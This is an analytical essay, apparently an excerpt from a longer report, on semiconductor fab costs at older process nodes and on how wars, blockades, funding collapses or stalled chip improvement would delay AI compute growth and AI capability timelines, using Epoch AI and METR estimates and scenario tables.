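At 7 nanometres, two fabs of 50,000 wafers a month could make nearly all of these processors. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity to run one year's output would cost about $9 billion a year. After five years of production at the same rate, the extra electricity would cost more than $40 billion a year, not much less than the whole frontier chain in the central estimate. At 28 nanometres, a single year's processors would use about 1,800 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 40 percent of US electricity generation.

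These ratios are rough because they come from TSMC's marketing figures for logic. Memory cells on the chip have shrunk much less than logic, so the true penalty for older nodes could be smaller. High-bandwidth memory sits outside the processor dies and would use about the same power as before. But spreading the work over 20 times as many chips means sending far more data between them, which takes energy and slows some calculations.

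Real products show a larger gap because designs have improved along with processes. NVIDIA's H100, made on a 5 nanometre-class process, does about 3.2 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as the 7 nanometre A100, while using 1.75 times the power. But a world that went back to 7 nanometres could keep its newer designs, so the ratios based on the process alone are the better guide.

Fabs for older processes cost less each, but more for the same amount of computing. By IBS's estimates, a 3 nanometre fab with capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion. If we assume round figures of $12 billion for a 7 nanometre fab of that size and $6 billion for a 28 nanometre one, matching the 3 nanometre fab's computing output would cost $37 billion at 7 nanometres and nearly $120 billion at 28. Using older processes lowers the minimum spending needed to produce any chips and saves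 most of the cost of developing new processes. It suits an economy that needs a moderate amount of computing much better than one that wants to train the largest AI models.

### Each new node costs more

These options could lower the minimum, but progress at the frontier has kept raising it. Filler and Reinhardt put the cost of a new fab at about $100 million for 180 nanometres and $10 billion for 5 nanometres. Much of that gap must come from differences in fab size, since full-sized fabs already cost billions of dollars around 2000. Filler and Reinhardt also report that a 5 nanometre chip costs about 20 times as much to design as a 28 nanometre one, so fewer customers can afford the newest process.

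Lithography machines are also getting more expensive. An ordinary EUV machine starts at about $180 million, and the next type, called high-NA, costs $400 million, according to LaPedus. A later type that ASML is working on could cost $1 billion.

Chipmakers do not have to buy every new machine. TSMC plans to avoid high-NA machines through at least 2029, when its A13 process is due, and expects to get the results it needs from cheaper machines. High-NA machines cost more and print only half the usual area in one exposure, so a large AI die would need two exposures joined together.

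TSMC's research budget has grown by about 20 percent a year. If AI cut the cost of the same research by a third, growth at that rate would cancel the saving in a little over two years. As long as TSMC has competitors, it has a strong reason to spend any savings on reaching the next node sooner.

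## How would losing scale change AI compute and AI timelines?

AI companies expect to buy far more computing power each year than the year before. If the chip industry only maintained its current output, they would fall well short of their plans. How far a shock would set them back depends on which source of growth it interrupts.

### More chips, better chips, more money

Epoch AI measures AI chip sales in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, measured by its peak number of 8-bit calculations per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when NVIDIA was ramping up the H100. Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips enter the sales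 figures.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold. Computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years, so spending must grow about 1.9-fold a year for the same growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found nearly the same pattern in the largest individual systems, where the number of chips and performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold.

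A single year can look very different. The second row of the table is based on summed quarterly sales estimates from Epoch AI. In each row, the first two numbers multiply to the total growth, and so do the last two.

| Growth per year | Number of chips | Computing power per chip | Spending | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (total 2.5×) | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.9× | 1.3× |
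| Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 (total 2.9×) | 1.2× | 2.4× | 1.8× | 1.6× |

Much of the improvement in that year came from bigger chips. NVIDIA's B200 has 2.5 times the computing power of the H100, which it replaced, but it contains two large dies instead of one, so each die is only about a quarter more powerful. Part of the gain attributed to better chips therefore comes from using more silicon, and depends on fab output as much as the number of chips does.

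Chip designers have also gained speed by using less precise numbers, because halving the precision roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do. AI calculations have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Performance per chip might therefore grow more slowly even without a shock.

### Which part would each shock hit?

A funding collapse would reduce spending first. As long as chip production remains the bottleneck that CNAS described, a small spending cut might have little effect on output because other buyers would probably replace any that dropped out, but a large cut would leave fabs idle.

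War can also cut funding. Investors in the Persian Gulf have reportedly put about $300 billion into AI, and Epoch AI thought losing their money might be the most important direct effect of the 2026 Iran war on AI. But they contribute on the order of tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion.

War, a blockade or a shortage of materials would reduce chip output almost immediately. The effect on AI would depend on which factories stopped. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's 3 to 5 nanometre wafers in 2025, but more than 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. If half of the logic fabs closed, AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers. But losing half of the packaging lines would cut output of AI chips by nearly half,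 because there would be almost no other customers to displace.

The same figures mean that AI chip output could keep growing for a while even if the world built no more logic fabs. AI companies could increase their share of advanced wafers about eightfold from 12 percent, as long as memory and packaging grew too. They have used some of that room since 2025.

Population decline and the loss of machine makers would mainly slow chip improvement. Fabs would still have their equipment and could keep producing current designs, so the number of chips might go on rising for years.

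### Three cases

The total computing power available follows a simple equation:

stock next year = stock this year − chips retired + new production

Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which brings it to about 20 million. If production grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it added about 35 million more, bringing the total to about 55 million by the end of the year.

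Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because they make little difference while sales are growing fast. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips from the latest two years account for 84 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Retirements matter more once growth stops, so the cases below assume that every chip lasts six years. If the trend continues, production in 2027 will be 2.5 × 35 million, or 87.5 million, and the stock will rise to about 143 million.

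| Stock in millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | Delay at end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 143 | 907 | 5,670 | none |
| Output stays flat | 90 | 158 | 210 | 3.6 years |
| Output stops for two years | 55 | 88 | 376 | 3.0 years |
| Chips stop improving | 110 | 327 | 843 | 2.1 years |

**If output stays flat**, the industry adds 35 million H100-equivalents every year. The stock reaches 210 million by the end of 2031, a level the trend passes around May 2028, so the delay is 3.6 years. The stock then stops growing, because new chips only replace those retired after six years, and the delay increases by a year every year.

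**Output stops for two years.** No new chips arrive in 2027 or 2028, but the stock hardly falls, because the chips due for retirement come from years when sales were tiny. Production restarts in 2029 at its 2026 level and then grows at the old rate, so it stays three years behind the trend. If engineers kept improving designs during the stoppage and fabs restarted at the output planned for 2027, the delay would be two years. It would be much longer if the industry had to rebuild Taiwan's fabs elsewhere, which might take four to eight years.

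**Chips stop improving.** The number of chips keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, but each new chip is no better than those of 2026. The delay grows by about half a year annually. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because buyers who no longer had to pay for better chips could buy more of the old ones. If spending still grew 1.9-fold a year and computing power per dollar stayed the same, the delay at the end of 2031 would be 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

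The trend can hardly last until 2031. Buyers spent about $51 billion on AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. If spending grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about $9.6 trillion a year by late 2031, nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Compute growth would probably slow before then even without a loss of scale, so the loss would likely cause a shorter delay than the table suggests.

### From compute to capabilities

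Forecasters have long used computing power to predict when AI will reach human level. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford it. Her median date was 2050. Later models added the effect of AI on AI research. Tom Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040, but with newer data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which reviews this history, extrapolates AI performance on software tasks instead of using the brain as a benchmark.

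Most of these models use "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. Together they raise effective compute 13-fold a year, and software accounts for 63 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The AI Futures Project also found that most of the progress in its simulations came from software.

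AI would still need new chips, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the experiments need compute. In METR's model, research output depends on human labour, automation and compute, and compute has by far the largest weight. With the middle values of METR's ranges, growth in compute alone nearly doubles research output every year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the dependence total. They studied METR's time horizon, the length of a software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their argument has three steps:

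1. The time horizon *Y* rises as a power of effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *C* is training compute. If effective compute grows by 1 percent, *Y* grows by *γ* percent.

2. Algorithms improve according to the same kind of equation that Jones used for knowledge, with experimental compute *E* in place of population:

   growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

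*A* grows at a steady rate only if the two terms on the right cancel out, so in the long run *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*.

3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

   growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

So if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

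The evidence for the first step is limited. The researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at roughly the same rate in both. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Their second step also rules out AI researchers improving algorithms quickly without more compute.

The two views give a range for the delay. Suppose a shock leaves compute permanently three years behind. If algorithms depend entirely on compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI capabilities also end up three years behind. If algorithms keep improving fivefold a year regardless, the delay is only

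3 × ln 2.5 / (ln 2.5 + ln 5) ≈ 1.1 years.

By the same method, the flat case delays AI capabilities by 1.3 to 3.6 years at the end of 2031, and the case in which chips stop improving delays them by 0.8 to 2.1 years.

### Research on existing chips

During a stoppage, progress would slow rather than stop, because AI companies would still have their chips. With compute constant, the equation for algorithms implies that software efficiency grows over *t* years by a factor of (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*), where *g* is its initial growth rate. With fivefold growth at the start (*g* = 1.61) and *β* at 0.65, the middle of METR's range, two years without new chips give

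(1 + 0.65 × 1.61 × 2)^(1/0.65) ≈ 5.7 times.

In two normal years, software and hardware together would have raised effective compute about 156-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the 5.7-fold gain during the stoppage equals about 0.7 years of normal progress, so AI would be about 1.3 years behind when the stoppage ended.

Owners of existing data centres would have good reason to keep them running, because electricity for an H100 costs roughly $1,000 a year in the United States, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000. Scarcity also keeps older chips in use. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that H100 rents had risen by around 30 percent since November because customers could not get newer models. Epoch AI estimates that about four years normally pass between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A shortage would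 presumably lengthen that period.

The leading AI companies could also take a larger share of existing AI chips, many of which others use today. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute could rent all the rest, it could keep growing fourfold a year for about 20 months without any new chips, but several companies could not do this at once.

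A company can move chips from experiments to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one to two years after growth in total compute slows. But it would leave less compute for finding better algorithms, so part of the effect of slower compute growth would come later.

The effect of a shock also depends on when it happens. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI systems become so good at choosing experiments that they improve quickly on a fixed number of chips. A stoppage in chip production after that point would do little to slow them. In others, the acceleration stalls until more compute arrives, and a stoppage would then delay superintelligence for about as long as it delayed the chips.

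### Forecasts of derailment

The best-known attempt to include such shocks in a forecast is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders in 2023. They listed ten conditions for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met. Three of the conditions concern large shocks:

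| Shock | Chance that it does not derail AI |
|---|---|
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

They put the chance of a severe conflict by 2042 at 40 percent and the chance that it would delay transformative AI beyond that year at 75 percent, for a combined probability of 30 percent. They considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan the most likely way for this to happen, and thought AI progress would make war more likely. A severe pandemic could cause a depression and reduce investment in new fabs. The chance of avoiding all three shocks was 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60 percent. Including the other seven conditions brought the overall probability to 0.4 percent.

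Critics objected that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, and that a forecaster can easily set each one too low by forgetting how much the success of the earlier steps should raise it. For example, a world that had already invented cheap, human-level AI would have an enormous incentive to rebuild its fabs.

The 75 percent also depends on how long before the deadline transformative AI would have arrived without a war. If it would have arrived in 2032, even an eight-year delay would still bring it two years before the deadline. The estimate makes more sense if transformative AI is expected around 2040, but progress since 2023 has made such late dates less plausible. In METR's model, the median date for automating 99 percent of AI research and development is mid-2032.

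None of the three shocks has derailed AI so far. The closest test was the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which coincided with record chip sales. But a war in the Gulf is weak evidence of what would happen if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

Most recent forecasts leave such shocks out. METR's model uses a fixed path for compute, with 2.6-fold growth until 2029 that gradually slows afterwards. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project says its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Its members had previously disagreed about whether to allow for slowdowns. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticised the group's forecasts for ignoring a possible conflict and called for separate forecasts for a world at war. In a discussion titled *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a commenter asked the group to revise the compute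 forecast behind its AI 2027 scenario.

The group does consider war in its tabletop exercises, which start partway through the AI 2027 scenario. Taiwan is sometimes invaded and a few games escalate to a world war, but most still end with superintelligence. However, players' choices are weak evidence about real fabs.

If AI is close, leaving war out of a forecast may not change the average arrival date much. A 40 percent chance of war spread evenly over the 19 years from 2024 to 2042 is about 2.7 percent a year, or 14 percent between the end of 2026 and mid-2032. If a war delayed AI by three years, it would add only about five months to the average forecast. War would matter much more at the late end of the range, where a forecaster who ignored it would be too confident that AI will have arrived.

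### Slow shocks and fast progress

We can also use the growth rate of AI compute to compare shocks that act at very different speeds. When output grows 2.5-fold a year, losing a fraction of it delays growth by the time output takes to recover.

| Change | How long it takes | Delay in output of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce shrinks by 1% a year, and output with it | 10 years | about 6 weeks |
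| A split into blocs raises chip prices by 35 to 65% | several years | 4 to 7 months |
| Output halves instead of growing 2.5-fold | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| Output stops, then restarts at its old level | 2 years | 3 years |

The first two rows count only the direct loss of output. If a smaller workforce or a split in trade also stopped chips from improving, the delay would grow by about half a year each year, as in the third case. But population decline would take decades to have that effect, and the world's population may not peak until the 2080s.

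AI capabilities change much faster than population. At the 2019 to 2025 rate, the time horizon would double 17 times in ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies, and that the gain from AI doubles every five months. If progress continues at anything like this pace, population decline will come far too late to affect whether AI automates most research. A war or a funding collapse in the next few years could still delay that automation.

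### AI as the fabs' best customer

AI also reduces the size of the economy needed to support fabrication, because it raises the share of income spent on chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in data centres, hardware and networks rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output during the AI boom. In the formula for the smallest income that can support fabrication, doubling the share spent on chips halves the income required.

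A single AI company now spends almost as much a year on computing and infrastructure as the smallest complete frontier chip industry would cost. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on them in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. The central estimate for the smallest frontier chip industry is $50 billion a year, though much of Anthropic's spending goes to electricity, buildings and cloud companies' profits rather than chips.

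More chips make AI systems more capable, customers pay more for them, and AI companies spend the extra revenue on more chips. After a war or an earthquake, this feedback loop would help recovery, because AI companies would still have customers and pay high prices for whatever the remaining fabs could make. A funding collapse would reverse the loop. AI companies would order fewer chips just as chipmakers had to pay for the fabs they had built to supply them, and slower progress in AI would then make it harder to win investors back.
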